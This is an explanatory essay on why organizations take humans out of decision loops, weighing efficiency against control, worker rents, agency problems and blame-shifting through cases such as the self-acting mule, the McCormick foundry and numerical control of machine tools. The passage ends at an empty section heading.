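# Why organizations remove humans from decision loops: motives beyond efficiency

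## What a decision loop is and why people are taken out of it

A decision loop is a repeated cycle in which information comes in, someone or something makes a choice, an action follows, and the result informs the next choice. Banks use such loops to decide on loans, insurers to pay or refuse claims, mills to set the pace of their machines, and websites to take down posts. For a long time people made nearly all such choices. Since the eighteenth century, employers have moved more and more of them into written rules, machines and software, usually giving cost, speed or accuracy as the reason. Economists and historians have argued for about fifty years over how much of this change those reasons explain.

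A customer applying for a loan sends the bank details of her income, debts and payment history. The bank approves or refuses the loan, and repayments over the following years show whether the decision was sound. A loan officer who must approve every application before money moves is in the loop. If a scoring program makes the decisions while the officer watches and can step in, she is on the loop. If she can neither approve nor stop anything, she is out of the loop, even if she still explains refusals to customers.

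Discretion is the officer's freedom to decide differently from the rule or the machine, and an override is her decision to replace the machine's output with her own. Whatever her formal position, an officer who has ten seconds for each file and must justify every disagreement to her manager will let through nearly everything the program proposes. That is nominal oversight, a human review that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. Meaningful oversight requires people with the information, time, competence, authority and protection to change an outcome. Lawmakers have written their own versions of it into statutes.

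### Five motives

An efficiency gain means getting the same result from fewer real resources, such as hours of work, materials and machines, or a better result from the same resources. If the program decides as well as the officer did and uses a tenth of the labour, the bank has made an efficiency gain. If the bank saves an hour of the officer's time by having the customer spend an hour typing in her own documents, the bank's accounts will show a gain, but there is none, because the work has only moved to the customer.

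Four other motives can lead to the same purchase:

- Managerial control is managers' power to set the pace, method and content of work without the consent of those who do it. Head office may want to change the lending rules in every branch overnight, whether or not the branches were lending badly.
- A worker rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Loan officers with a strong union may earn one, and a bank that replaces them keeps the money.
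- An agency problem is a conflict of interest between an organization and the employee who decides on its behalf. An officer on commission has a reason to approve weak loans.
- Responsibility shifting means handing a decision to another person or a machine so that blame or liability falls elsewhere. A manager who fears a discrimination complaint may like being able to point to a vendor's score.

The motives overlap. Curbing an agency problem often improves efficiency too, for example by reducing the number of bad loans. Giving efficiency as the reason becomes a problem when the organization's saving is a loss to someone else.

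### The dispute over the factory

The modern argument about why organizations take decisions away from people began with the textile industry. Before factories, English merchants used a "putting-out" system, in which they delivered wool or cotton to cottages and paid families by the piece to spin and weave it. The economist Stephen Marglin, in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), rejected the usual explanation that factories replaced this system because water wheels and steam engines needed many workers under one roof. Cottage workers decided when and how hard they worked, and as wages rose many of them chose more leisure, which made sense for them but badly hurt the merchants. Parliament tried to help the merchants with a 1749 act that gave domestic woollen workers twenty-one days to return finished work, and a 1777 act that cut this to eight. In Marglin's view, the factory did what these acts could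 not, because it let workers decide only whether to work at all.

Marglin's claim about efficiency was that factory discipline brought more output for more labour, "not more output for the same input". In economics, a production function gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Better technology shifts the function, whereas discipline, he argued, only moved the employer along it. In an invented example, a weaver at home works 40 hours, weaves 40 yards and earns 40 pence. In the employer's shed she works 60 hours on the same loom, weaves 60 yards and earns 48 pence. The labour cost of a yard falls from 1 penny to 0.8, although a yard still takes an hour to weave.

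Marglin's best evidence comes from places where the tools stayed the same. Benjamin Gott, a Yorkshire wool manufacturer, ran a factory for a quarter of a century from 1793 without using power in his spinning or weaving rooms, and he seems to have made a satisfactory profit. Cotton masters gathered weavers into sheds, a few of them with 150 or 200 handlooms, before the power loom was practical. Marglin also emphasizes the case of John Wyatt and Lewis Paul, who built a roller-spinning machine decades before Richard Arkwright grew rich from a similar one. People in their circle wrote repeatedly about discipline. Edward Cave, a backer, wrote to Paul that "I have not half my people come to work today", and when Wyatt visited the Northampton mill in 1743, he found only four frames running regularly because there weren't enough workers for a fifth.

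This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. No model of the Wyatt-Paul machine survives, and historians disagree about how close it came to Arkwright's, so it may have failed for mechanical reasons. Marglin had no overall estimate of how common the handloom sheds were. The sheds may also have brought other savings, even though they used the same loom. The historian Maxine Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, discusses Marglin alongside the economist Oliver Williamson, who credited the factory with better quality control, smaller stocks and less transport.

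Marglin was mostly concerned with hours and effort. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), looked at the decisions made in the work itself. His main source is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist at a lathe in Taylor's day had to choose what Taylor counted as twelve variables, including the speed, the depth of cut and the shape of the tool. Starting at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880, Taylor tested these variables for twenty-six years, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel, and reduced the results to a slide rule. From then on his machinists still ran the lathes, but they had to follow instructions that a planning office worked out from those tests. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, and thinks its purposes were control and cheaper labour. Taylor had written that his system would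 reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who therefore cost less, ran almost all the machines.

Braverman concedes that the drive to mechanize comes from the effort to raise productivity, though he adds that the employer's interests shape how people are then arranged around the machine. A slide rule that finds the best cut yields more metalwork from the same labour, which is an efficiency gain by any definition. Taylor's most famous case is harder to classify. By his own account, he raised the pig iron that one man loaded in a day from 12½ tons to 47½ and the man's pay from $1.15 to $1.85, which cut the labour cost per ton from about 9 cents to 4. But he also admitted that only one man in eight could keep up the pace, so much of the saving came from extra exertion by unusually strong men. The method also appealed to people who weren't capitalists.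 Ian Roper, in *The changing practice and sociological study of management control*, counts Lenin among the converts, though Lenin had his own reasons to want control over workers.

David Landes, an economic historian whose work Marglin had drawn on, replied in 1986 with *What Do Bosses Really Do?*. He granted that employers wanted control, but thought the wish was never enough. Cottage labour was so cheap, he argued, that a workshop full of ordinary tools could not have outcompeted it. In a line that Berg quotes, he wrote that what made the factory succeed was "not the wish, but the muscle: the machines and the engines".

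Landes and Marglin disagree partly about what "efficiency" means. Landes uses it to mean doing the job for less money, including by using cheaper inputs. Berg reproduces an eighteenth-century description of a Birmingham button maker who stamped at least twice as many buttons when a child placed and removed them for him. The man earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child a penny or two. Some of the saving was real, because the man no longer stopped to move the buttons, but some came only from paying children badly. Landes can count the whole saving as efficiency and Marglin cannot, without either being wrong about the facts.

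Later work challenges both Marglin and Landes on the facts. Berg thinks Marglin overlooked the machine, which gave employers much more control over the work than supervision had. In *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, Michael Huberman (1991) studied the records of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester cotton-spinning firm, and found that bringing workers into a factory guaranteed employers very little control. The spinners still controlled how the work ran, refused to produce more without a share of the gains, and obtained stable piece rates, which the Manchester price list of 1829 then codified. Berg also points out that the superiority of the new machines was less obvious at the time than Landes suggests. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 spinning jennies, the hand-worked machines that spun many threads at once, and France had fewer than 900.

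In *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization*, Richard Langlois (1994) argues firmly for efficiency, but on different grounds. Growing and predictable demand made it worth buying expensive machinery, and the more a machine costs, the more its owner loses when the person tending it slows down, because an idle machine wastes a real resource. If so, Marglin's argument is strong for the handloom and the spinning jenny but weakens as equipment gets more expensive.

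Langlois discusses a calculation by the economic historian Gregory Clark that factory hands earned 60 percent more with discipline than they could have without it. Clark takes this as a sign that they accepted discipline in exchange for higher pay. Marglin argues that most of them had no decent alternative. Where cottage weaving remained open, some 250,000 people stuck with it well into the nineteenth century on abysmal pay. Both can be true, and the higher wage doesn't show how many workers would have taken a third option, such as a mill they ran themselves. The economist Paul Samuelson had asked why labour didn't simply hire capital. One likely reason is lack of credit, a subject Berg thinks historians have neglected. Many outworkers were already in debt to the merchant who supplied them.

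### What pays the firm and what raises total output

Strikes are the hardest case for the definition of efficiency. When spinners walk out, the mill loses the yarn they would have made. Using a machine that needs no spinners prevents that loss, which looks like a gain in efficiency but is also a very clear gain in control.

Let S be the value of the output that a firm expects to lose to strikes in a year, T the extra pay its workers win because they can strike, and C the value of the additional resources that a strike-proof method uses. The firm gains S + T − C by switching to that method, but society as a whole gains only S − C, because T is a transfer from workers to the firm. Suppose S is £5,000 and T is £10,000. If C is £3,000, the switch raises total output by £2,000 and counts as an efficiency gain, regardless of how the owner felt about the union. If C is £8,000, the owner still gains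 £7,000, but total output falls by £3,000. The switch is profitable for the firm but wastes resources whenever C is between £5,000 and £15,000.

A single purchase can produce three kinds of gain. Preserving output that a strike would have destroyed is an efficiency gain, while avoiding pay that workers would have won by threatening to strike falls under worker rents. If managers can also set the pace of work afterwards without asking anyone, that is a gain in control.

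S is easy to overstate. If a mill makes up the lost weeks with overtime, or a rival fills the orders, the country loses less than the firm does. A strike threat that is never carried out destroys nothing. The owner could also have avoided losing the yarn by agreeing to the pay demand, which uses up no real resources. The machine therefore looks efficient compared with continued strikes, but much less so compared with a settlement.

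Economists have a serious reply to this, called the hold-up problem. If workers can claim the return on a machine once the owner has paid for it, the owner may never buy it, and output suffers even without a strike. Langlois describes a version in which each worker owns a tool that the others depend on and can threaten to withdraw it. Putting the tools under one owner removes that threat or replaces it with union bargaining. The importance of this problem varies from case to case, and anyone who relies on the argument should be able to name the investment that bargaining held back.

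### Five tests of motive

Profit alone can't separate the motives, since any of the five can raise it. Other evidence can, up to a point.

Internal documents are the most direct evidence of motive. When Cave complained about his absent workers, he was writing privately to a business partner and had no public to impress. Taylor's remark about cheaper men is weaker evidence of what employers privately wanted, because he was selling them a system. Documents can show that managers wanted something but, as Landes objected, not that this desire decided the matter. If a file mentions only cost, that may be because cost was the argument the board would accept.

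Timing helps identify the motive when a change comes soon after a strike, a union vote or a scandal and no new technique or fall in prices explains it. Timing can also rule out a cause. Marglin cites newspaper notices of handloom sheds from the 1780s and 1790s, too early for the powerloom to have been the reason for them. But a strike that raises wages also makes a machine a better investment, so buying one the following year is consistent with either cutting costs or wanting to break the union. Managers may even have ordered the machine before the dispute began.

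A rejected alternative is stronger evidence, provided that it really was as productive as the option chosen. Cottagers could have used Arkwright's water frame, although it became the standard example of a machine that required a factory. The frame he patented in 1769 was small and had a handle, and a historian whom Berg quotes reports that a replica in London's Science Museum "spins beautifully". But Arkwright's partnership restricted licences to units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. The technology therefore didn't make factories unavoidable. This isn't evidence that the partners wanted to discipline spinners, because the same historian suspects they were afraid that cottagers would copy the machine and escape the patent. We also can't learn much about the cost of a pound of yarn from a replica that spins well. David Noble's study of American machine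 tools relies heavily on this kind of evidence and faces the same objections.

An organization that removes people from decisions only for efficiency should bring them back if errors or costs rise. If it does, that supports the efficiency explanation. If it doesn't, it probably has another motive, although managers also stick with bad purchases out of pride or because they expect early faults to pass. The worse results may also fall on customers and not show up in the firm's own figures, leaving it no reason to reverse the change.

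Finally, which workers a firm replaces can indicate its motive. If it replaces those who could halt production or hold out for more pay, and keeps others whose jobs a machine could do just as easily, it is probably after control or rents, meaning pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Economic models of worker rents make this a testable prediction. But high pay is also an ordinary reason to mechanize. Braverman himself cites a finding that low wages in poultry packing slowed the arrival of new machinery. The motive therefore depends on why the pay was high. If the skill was scarce everywhere, the workers could have earned as much from another employer, and the firm had no rent to capture.

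## The self-acting spinning mule and other machines bought to break strikes

The men who ran the spinning mules were the best-paid workers in a Lancashire cotton mill of the 1820s, and when they went on strike, everyone else in the mill had to stop work too. A machine that replaced them could save labour, end their wage premium and give managers control of the spinning room.

### What the spinner did and what the machine took over

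A mule makes yarn in a repeated cycle. Rollers feed out soft strands of cotton while a carriage holding hundreds of spindles rolls about five feet away from them, stretching and twisting the cotton. In large mills, steam or water already powered this outward run, but the spinner did the rest. He briefly turned the spindles backwards to free the coils of yarn at their tips, and lowered a wire across the threads to guide them. Then he pushed the carriage back while turning the spindles with a hand wheel, winding the yarn onto each one in a firm cone. He had to keep changing the speed because the thick part of the cone takes up more yarn per turn than the thin part. Winding too fast snapped the threads, and winding too slowly let them go slack and snarl. The cycle repeated several times a minute, so he could soon see how well he had judged the speed and try again.

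Richard Roberts, a Manchester machine builder, replaced the mechanism that drove the mule's carriage and spindles. His self-acting mule automatically reversed the spindles, moved the guide wire, brought the carriage back and varied the winding speed. The spinner now supervised the winding instead of controlling it. People still had to rejoin broken threads, remove the full cones and stop the machine when something went wrong.

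Roberts built the machine at the request of employers facing a strike. Trade unions were common in England but illegal until 1824, when Parliament repealed the Combination Acts that banned them. Aurich and Dittmar (2023) note in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* that the Prime Minister said he hadn't known what was in the bill. The reformers who urged repeal expected unions to fade away once the law stopped persecuting them, but strikes surged. In 1825 Parliament restored some of the restrictions but left unions legal.

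Samuel Smiles, a Victorian biographer of engineers, tells the story in *Industrial Biography* (1863). During a long strike of mule spinners in 1824, a mill owner named Ashton and two others asked Roberts for a mule that could run itself. According to Smiles, the owners wanted to be "in some measure independent of the more refractory class of their workmen". Roberts replied that he knew nothing about cotton spinning. They came back twice, and on the third visit they appealed to his business partner, Thomas Sharp. Roberts had been thinking about the problem since the first visit, and after four months of close study he had a machine, which he patented in 1825.

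Smiles published this almost forty years after the event, and his preface thanks Roberts for help with the book, so the story comes partly from Roberts himself. Roberts had no obvious reason to invent the owners' visits, though, and an obituary reprinted by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, also attributes the machine to the strikes.

William Strutt of Derby and William Kelly of New Lanark had both built self-acting mules before the 1824 strike, and Maurice de Jongh of Warrington patented one on the same day as Roberts. James Wheeler, a historian of Manchester whom Aurich and Dittmar quote, wrote in 1836 that inventors had worked on mechanization for twenty-four years, but most eagerly when manufacturers faced an actual or threatened strike. The 1824 strike probably sped up the development of a machine that mill owners already wanted.

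Mill owners also had ordinary reasons to want the self-acting mule. Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts* reproduces a November 1825 newspaper report of a trial on 120 spindles in a badly heated room. The machine generally ran for half an hour without breaking a thread on the return run. It kept the tension even and lost no time between movements, and the new mechanism would cost little more than the old one. If it performed as well in daily use, the mule would have made even a mill without a union more efficient.

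Roberts's 1825 machine was not a success, and he patented an improved version in 1830, after development work that cost £12,000. By 1839 his firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits and had to petition for an extension of the patent. Mill owners evidently didn't want control enough to buy a machine that did not yet spin well, much as Landes argued about the factory.

The reasons for later purchases are also hard to establish. In December 1836 a Preston newspaper reported that local owners were thinking of adopting self-acting mules, mainly so that they could employ adults such as handloom weavers as assistants, because the Factory Act had restricted the employment of children. Preston's spinners were on strike that winter, so the paper may have been repeating a reason that sounded better than breaking the strike.

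Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist and champion of the factory system, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835, reprinted in part by Fordham University) that every improvement in machinery aims to do without human labour or to make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children, or trained craftsmen with ordinary labourers. He thought the self-acting mule would "discharge the greater part of the men spinners" and keep the adolescents and children. He cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly forty men paid about 25 shillings each. That figure counts only the men's wages and does not subtract the cost of the new machines.

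### Other machines that followed strikes

Labour disputes helped prompt other machines too. The engineer William Fairbairn's boilermakers went on strike in 1837, when a stoppage would have been especially damaging. He wrote that he "determined to do without them", and produced a riveting machine. In 1848 the contractors for the Conway Tubular Bridge in Wales, short of time and in dispute with their workmen, persuaded Roberts to design a machine for punching holes in iron plates. Smiles adds that punching by hand had been slow, expensive and inaccurate, so the machine would have been useful even without a dispute.

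Tine Bruland's *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982) uses cases from cotton spinning, calico printing and wool combing to argue more generally that conflict directs inventors' attention to particular jobs. The resulting machines may still have been efficient, because a strike can lead an employer to a better method that he would otherwise have found years later.

People with opposite politics told these stories, but that makes the stories only slightly more credible. Karl Marx wanted to show that machinery was a weapon against workers. Edward Tufnell, who attributed the wool-combing machine to a strike of 1833, was writing a tract about trade unions, and the lesson that strikers destroy their own jobs was useful to employers. Both had a reason to cite only the strikes that led to new machines.

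### Counting strikes and patents

To get round this problem, Aurich and Dittmar collected more than 500 reports of strikes that *The Times* printed between 1790 and 1849, sorted them by industry and year, and compared them with the number of patents in each of 21 industries. Their statistical model compares each industry with itself in other years, after allowing for anything that raised or lowered patenting across all industries in a given year.

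On average, each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents across industries and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The size of the change after 1824 is less clear. Aurich and Dittmar report in their introduction that each additional report in textiles was then associated with a further 7.6 percent increase in patents, but the figure in their main results is 5 to 6 percent. This figure is how much more the association strengthened in textiles than in other industries. The total association in textiles is easier to interpret. It rose from about 0.6 percent per report before 1824 to 4.2 percent afterwards, or from 1.8 to 3.8 percent when they compare only years within the same decade. In an industry with fifty patents a year, 4 percent is two patents.

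Outside textiles the link weakened after 1824, which doesn't fit well with the idea that legal unions made employers in general keener on machines. Aurich and Dittmar argue that the old laws against unions had mattered most in the new textile trades, while established craftsmen had organized despite them. That is plausible, but it makes the result depend heavily on one industry.

A boom might also produce both strikes and patents, since workers often strike when trade is good and employers then have money to spend on inventions. To check this, Aurich and Dittmar controlled for current and past output in the seven industries with usable figures, and for wages in four of them. The result for textiles barely changed. Patents also did not rise before strikes, as they might have if workers were striking against new inventions. Some evidence suggested that patents rose further in the year after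 a strike.

After 1824, the link in textiles was stronger for patents of above-average quality than for the rest, with quality measured by how often later reference works mentioned a patent. But the link disappeared for the top 5 percent. The self-acting mule, the most famous example, probably belongs in that top group, so it may not be typical.

Aurich and Dittmar also divided 38 textile jobs into 13 whose workers had some kind of union before 1824 and 25 whose workers had none. After unions were legalized that year, patents shifted towards the jobs without unions, especially in years with many strikes. Relative wages in the better-paid factory jobs fell by over a quarter. These results fit with employers looking for methods that relied on less organized workers, but a patent that affects a job may either create work for the people who do it or replace them. Spinners had organized early,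 so the self-acting mule would presumably count as a patent for a union job. Aurich and Dittmar separately report that strikes in a particular job led to more patents aimed at that job.

The study, a preliminary draft dated July 2023, gives good reason to think that strikes had some connection to invention. It can't show whether employers wanted steadier output, lower pay or control, because a strike gives them reason to want all three. Patents also don't show who bought the machines. The study dates the self-acting mule from its 1825 patent, years before the machine worked well enough to sell.

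### Why the spinners kept their authority

Ure's forecast was wrong. Men, now called minders, kept running the new mules well into the twentieth century. William Lazonick, an economic historian, explained why in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979). Roberts had mechanized the winding, but someone still had to keep each mule in adjustment, watch the quality of the yarn and manage the assistants, called piecers, who rejoined broken threads. On a typical mule of the 1920s, with 1,200 spindles, five or six threads broke every minute.

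Minders usually hired the piecers and paid them out of their own piece-rate earnings. This suited the owner, who got a supervisor with a strong interest in output without paying him a separate salary. Huberman cites a survey of nineteen spinning firms in which an average of 48 percent of spinners mistreated their piecers. An owner who got rid of the minders would have needed overlookers instead, and Huberman takes their rising real wages as a sign that overlookers were scarce.

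Lazonick (1981) notes in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* that some Lancashire employers and some piecers tried to break up this system, but both failed. His wage figures imply that in the 1890s a minder in Oldham still earned about twice as much as his senior assistant, the "big piecer". Big piecers commonly learned the minder's job and then waited years for their own pair of mules, so a good part of that gap was probably economic rent.

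Historians disagree about how much the minders' position depended on skill. Mary Freifeld (1986) attributed the absence of women partly to a break in training. Mothers and older women workers had stopped teaching mule spinning to the next generation, so few women were ready to run the new machines when they came. Lazonick gives more weight to the minder's authority over the piecers. Either explanation undermines Ure's assumption that any adolescent could do the remaining work once the machine did the winding.

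The minders also kept their union. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, early historians of trade unionism, thought that spinners' unions were short-lived and had limited influence until about 1850, although later historians see more continuity. In the Webbs' view, the spinners built their lasting organization in the same decades that the machine meant to defeat them was spreading.

In Aurich and Dittmar's wage series, pay on the hand mule fell after the self-acting mule arrived. The new machine also brought lower-paid jobs. Employers recovered part of the spinners' wage premium but gained little control over the spinning room, because they had mechanized only a set of hand movements and the minder still supervised the workers.

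### The McCormick foundry

Cyrus McCormick's reaper works in Chicago is the best-known case of an owner supposedly buying machines that did the job worse than people. In the spring of 1885 its foundry moulders struck and forced the company to reverse a pay cut. A moulder packs damp sand around a wooden pattern, then lifts the pattern out to leave a hollow for the molten iron. He judges by hand how wet the sand should be and how tightly to pack it. Around the time of the strike, the company put in pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled labourers could operate.

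The historian Robert Ozanne described the episode in his 1967 history of labour relations at the company, and the political theorist Langdon Winner made it famous in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). By Winner's account, the machines were largely untested and cost an estimated $500,000. Cyrus McCormick II, the founder's son, saw them as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organized the union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method, and the company abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

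The timing and the remark about the "bad element" are good evidence that McCormick wanted to get rid of the union, but they don't show that he expected bad castings. New machines often perform worse than expected, and an owner who cared only about cost would also have scrapped them after three poor years. Proving that he knowingly paid for worse work would require evidence that, once he knew how the machines performed, he kept them running because of the union.

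Moulding machines did eventually become profitable. Kennedy (1911), in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry*, wrote that conditions outside anyone's control were making them "ever more profitable", and that foundries were installing more of them despite the moulders' resistance. He was writing in a socialist magazine, so he had no reason to flatter the owners. McCormick's idea may have been sound, but he may have bought the machines too early because the strike made him less patient.

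The higher cost of the castings also has to be weighed against any reapers the company would have lost to further strikes, and Winner gives no figure for those. It is also unclear how much the machines contributed to the union's defeat. The company locked out its workers in February 1886 and reopened with non-union men under police protection. Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* describes the firm as "notoriously antiunion" and gives it a central part in the May 1886 strike that ended in the Haymarket violence. An employer willing to use such measures might have broken the moulders' union with the old equipment.

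The best-known criticism of Winner's essay, by the sociologist Bernward Joerges in 1999, is about a different example, the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. The evidence for the foundry story still comes mainly from Ozanne. If his account is right, it is better evidence of motive than anything we have for the mule, because it includes the owner's words from the time.

Elsewhere, the moulders' union came to accept the machines. Kennedy reports that around 1904 its national convention declared that it did not oppose them and opened membership to the people who ran them. McCormick's successor company, International Harvester, remained hostile to unions for decades, but its workers organized the plants in the 1930s.

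## Machine tools and telephone exchanges: two American choices compared

In the late 1940s, American engineers were developing two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the movements as code. Numerical control won almost completely. The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011) that this was in large part because managers wanted to take decisions away from machinists.

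### How each system makes a part

Suppose a shop needs 200 aluminium brackets with a curved edge. On an ordinary milling machine, a machinist reads the blueprint, clamps down a block of metal and turns handles to move it past the cutter. He chooses the order and depth of the cuts, how fast the cutter spins and how fast the metal moves past it. He measures, listens and adjusts as he goes, so he is in the loop for all 200 brackets.

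With record-playback, he makes only the first bracket this way, while a magnetic tape records how the machine moves in each direction. For the curve, he can guide a stylus around a metal template. Afterwards he can record over a mistake or cut out the pauses he took to measure. The tape then drives the machine through the same movements, and someone with less training loads and unloads the other 199 blocks. The choices on the tape are the machinist's, including small adjustments he makes without thinking.

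With numerical control, the programmer doesn't need to touch the machine. He works out from the blueprint what cuts the bracket needs, describes the cutter's path mathematically, and breaks it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape, often with a computer's help. After a trial run to find the programmer's errors, an operator loads the metal, starts the tape and watches. The operator is on the loop, able to stop the machine or slow it with a dial that machinists call an override.

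Either system could reduce the number of skilled machinists a factory needed. An engineering manager at General Electric (GE) described record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and the company expected to hire lower-paid people to run the tapes. But a skilled machinist had to record a new tape for each new part, so Noble thinks record-playback would have given skilled workers a lasting role, which their unions could have defended more easily than a claim to programming jobs in the office.

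His case rests on three claims: that record-playback worked, that companies dropped it because it left decisions with machinists, and that the Air Force, rather than cost-conscious manufacturers, created the market for numerical control. If he is right about all three, the two systems never competed on the cost of an ordinary part.

### Whether record-playback worked

Two GE engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated a record-playback lathe in Schenectady, New York, in 1947. It repeated movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as commercial machines of the time that copied a template directly. The Canadian inventor Eric Leaver showed a very similar system the same year. Engineers at the Gisholt company in Wisconsin later built a version with a console on which machinists could prepare tapes without tying up the machine.

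None of these systems got much testing in daily production. GE's engineers did the machining for the demonstrations themselves, in a laboratory, on a lathe that moved in only two dimensions. They had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization, and the control, with about two hundred electronic tubes, looked too complex for a shop floor. They had ideas for fixing several faults but no money left to try them. Holmes himself thought the lack of a complete working system put buyers off. GE sold one system, and Gisholt took several orders but never delivered a machine.

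Record-playback therefore worked as a prototype, but nobody knows what a part made with it would have cost in regular use. Recording a movement and repeating it was the usual method for industrial robots until shortly before Noble wrote. This is a slight problem for his argument, because it means that managers didn't object to recorded movements everywhere.

### Whether managers dropped it to gain control

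Noble's best evidence comes from the people who tried to sell the system. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told him that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", including its feeds, speeds and output. Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, said managers preferred numerical control because there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". Several GE employees remembered a visitor from a machine-tool company who wanted a machine to "do what I say, not what I do".

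These are recollections, some from about thirty years later, and mostly from the sellers rather than the companies that declined to buy. Noble also cites an earlier document in which a designer of numerical control systems wrote that manual programming left speeds, feeds and the order of operations to the people at the machine, and called this an "unfavorable feature." This shows that the concern existed at the time, but not how many buyers shared it.

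Noble acknowledges that the visitor's remark also meant that a recording can repeat only what a machinist can do. Buyers wanted machines that could do more. Harry Palmer, Holmes's boss, also blamed GE's marketing. The company dealt with machine-tool builders, who didn't want to make their own designs obsolete, and never advertised the system to the shops that might have used it.

The timing fits a control motive only loosely. GE's workers went on strike in January 1946, closing its plants, and won a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. The company then took a much harder line with the union. Holmes's automation project began later that year, with management's support. But the project produced the record-playback machine, which depended on machinists. The strike may explain why GE wanted automation, but it can't explain why the company gave up on record-playback.

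Even where managers plainly wanted control, they often wanted it to increase production. Bethlehem Steel asked GE for an automatic machine to grind steel rolls because its operators had settled on a daily quota of, say, eight. If the quota left an expensive grinder idle for part of each shift, ending it was partly an efficiency gain, as Langlois argued about costly machinery. Ending it was more like Marglin's factory discipline if the extra rolls came from harder work. Noble doesn't provide the figures needed to distinguish these explanations.

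In *Automation Madness*, an interview by Shorrock and Selvaggio (1984), Noble cited a study that found direct labour made up about 10 percent of production costs in metalworking, while 80 percent of engineering effort went into reducing it. He took this as a sign that cost was not the real concern. But engineers may have worked on the cost they knew how to cut, and machines that save labour can also reduce scrap and inventory.

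*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, records that most academic reviews of the book were favourable, but that the labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, attacked "the dogmatism of his approach". Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that Noble had disregarded economic explanations of innovation in favour of social and political ones. I think Smith's complaint is fair about the decision to drop record-playback.

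### The Air Force's machines

The evidence for Noble's account of the Air Force is much stronger. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, won an Air Force contract in 1949 to develop automatic machining and hired the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do much of the research. MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, but machine-tool builders were reluctant to invest their own money in the technology. In 1955 Air Force officials changed the specifications in a programme for stockpiling machine tools. They eventually ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, and paid to install them in contractors' factories and teach the contractors to use them. Only about three such systems existed at the time. Public spending on the technology totalled at least $62 million, or almost $600,000 per machine ordered, although the money also paid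 for a decade of research.

This evidence weakens the claim about control. GE won the orders for the controls on 55 of the 105 machines. That much guaranteed business in numerical control gave GE a good commercial reason to abandon a rival system it had sold only once, regardless of its attitude toward machinists.

The argument within the Air Force over the two systems had little to do with machinists either. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, urged his superiors in 1951 to back record-playback because it was simpler and needed no high-speed computer. Noble attributes Edwards's defeat mainly to the Air Force's investment in MIT's digital computing, which it also wanted for air defence. Edwards proposed making the recordings on a small "office version" of a milling machine so that production machines wouldn't stand idle. If the Air Force had listened to him, record-playback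 might have moved into the office as well.

Some aircraft parts were also extremely hard to make by hand. A machinist can move a cutter along three straight axes, but some wing and engine parts require it to tilt in two more directions at the same time. In an earlier essay, *Social choice in machine design* (1979), Noble concedes that neither record-playback nor manual methods could do the four- and five-axis machining the Air Force required. Engineers had been more hopeful about record-playback in 1951. The machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis won a contract for a Lockheed wing-skin mill with a record-playback design that used templates. It was the only record-playback system GE sold, and Giddings and Lewis switched to numerical control before regular production began.

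For these parts, numerical control was clearly an efficiency gain, since the alternatives couldn't make them. Noble replies that machinists could do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs. Yet ordinary shops had to work with a technology designed for aircraft. The Air Force insisted on a programming language called APT, which could handle five axes and let contractors exchange work in an emergency, but which needed large computers and, at first, professional mathematicians. Aircraft companies that had their own simpler languages switched to APT to keep their military contracts. Those contracts covered their costs, while small firms had no such help. Chiles (1986), reviewing the spread of numerical control in Europe and America, likewise traced problems with the technology to its early sponsorship by the aerospace industry.

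### Where the machines ended up

In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* printed in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, argued that small workshops would have had little use for numerical control if it had mainly served large companies' wish for control. Most firms in his industry were job shops, which make small batches to order, and over half had fewer than ten employees. They liked numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, too many for hand work and too few for a specialized machine. Kuttner thought that job shops had about 90 percent of the machines. He had never seen numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge.

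James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied that this couldn't be right. According to a 1983 survey by the trade journal *American Machinist*, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the numerically controlled equipment. Those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Fallows added that the smallest plants were increasing their share as prices fell.

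His figures refute Kuttner's 90 percent, but they offer little support for Noble's argument. By 1983, numerically controlled tools made up as large a share of the machine tools in small shops as in large ones. An owner who works beside three machinists has much less need of a tape to control them. But these shops were buying thirty years after the original choice, when computers were far cheaper and record-playback was no longer for sale. Their purchases show that numerical control had become useful to them, but not that it would have beaten a well-funded rival in 1955.

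### The experiment at Lynn

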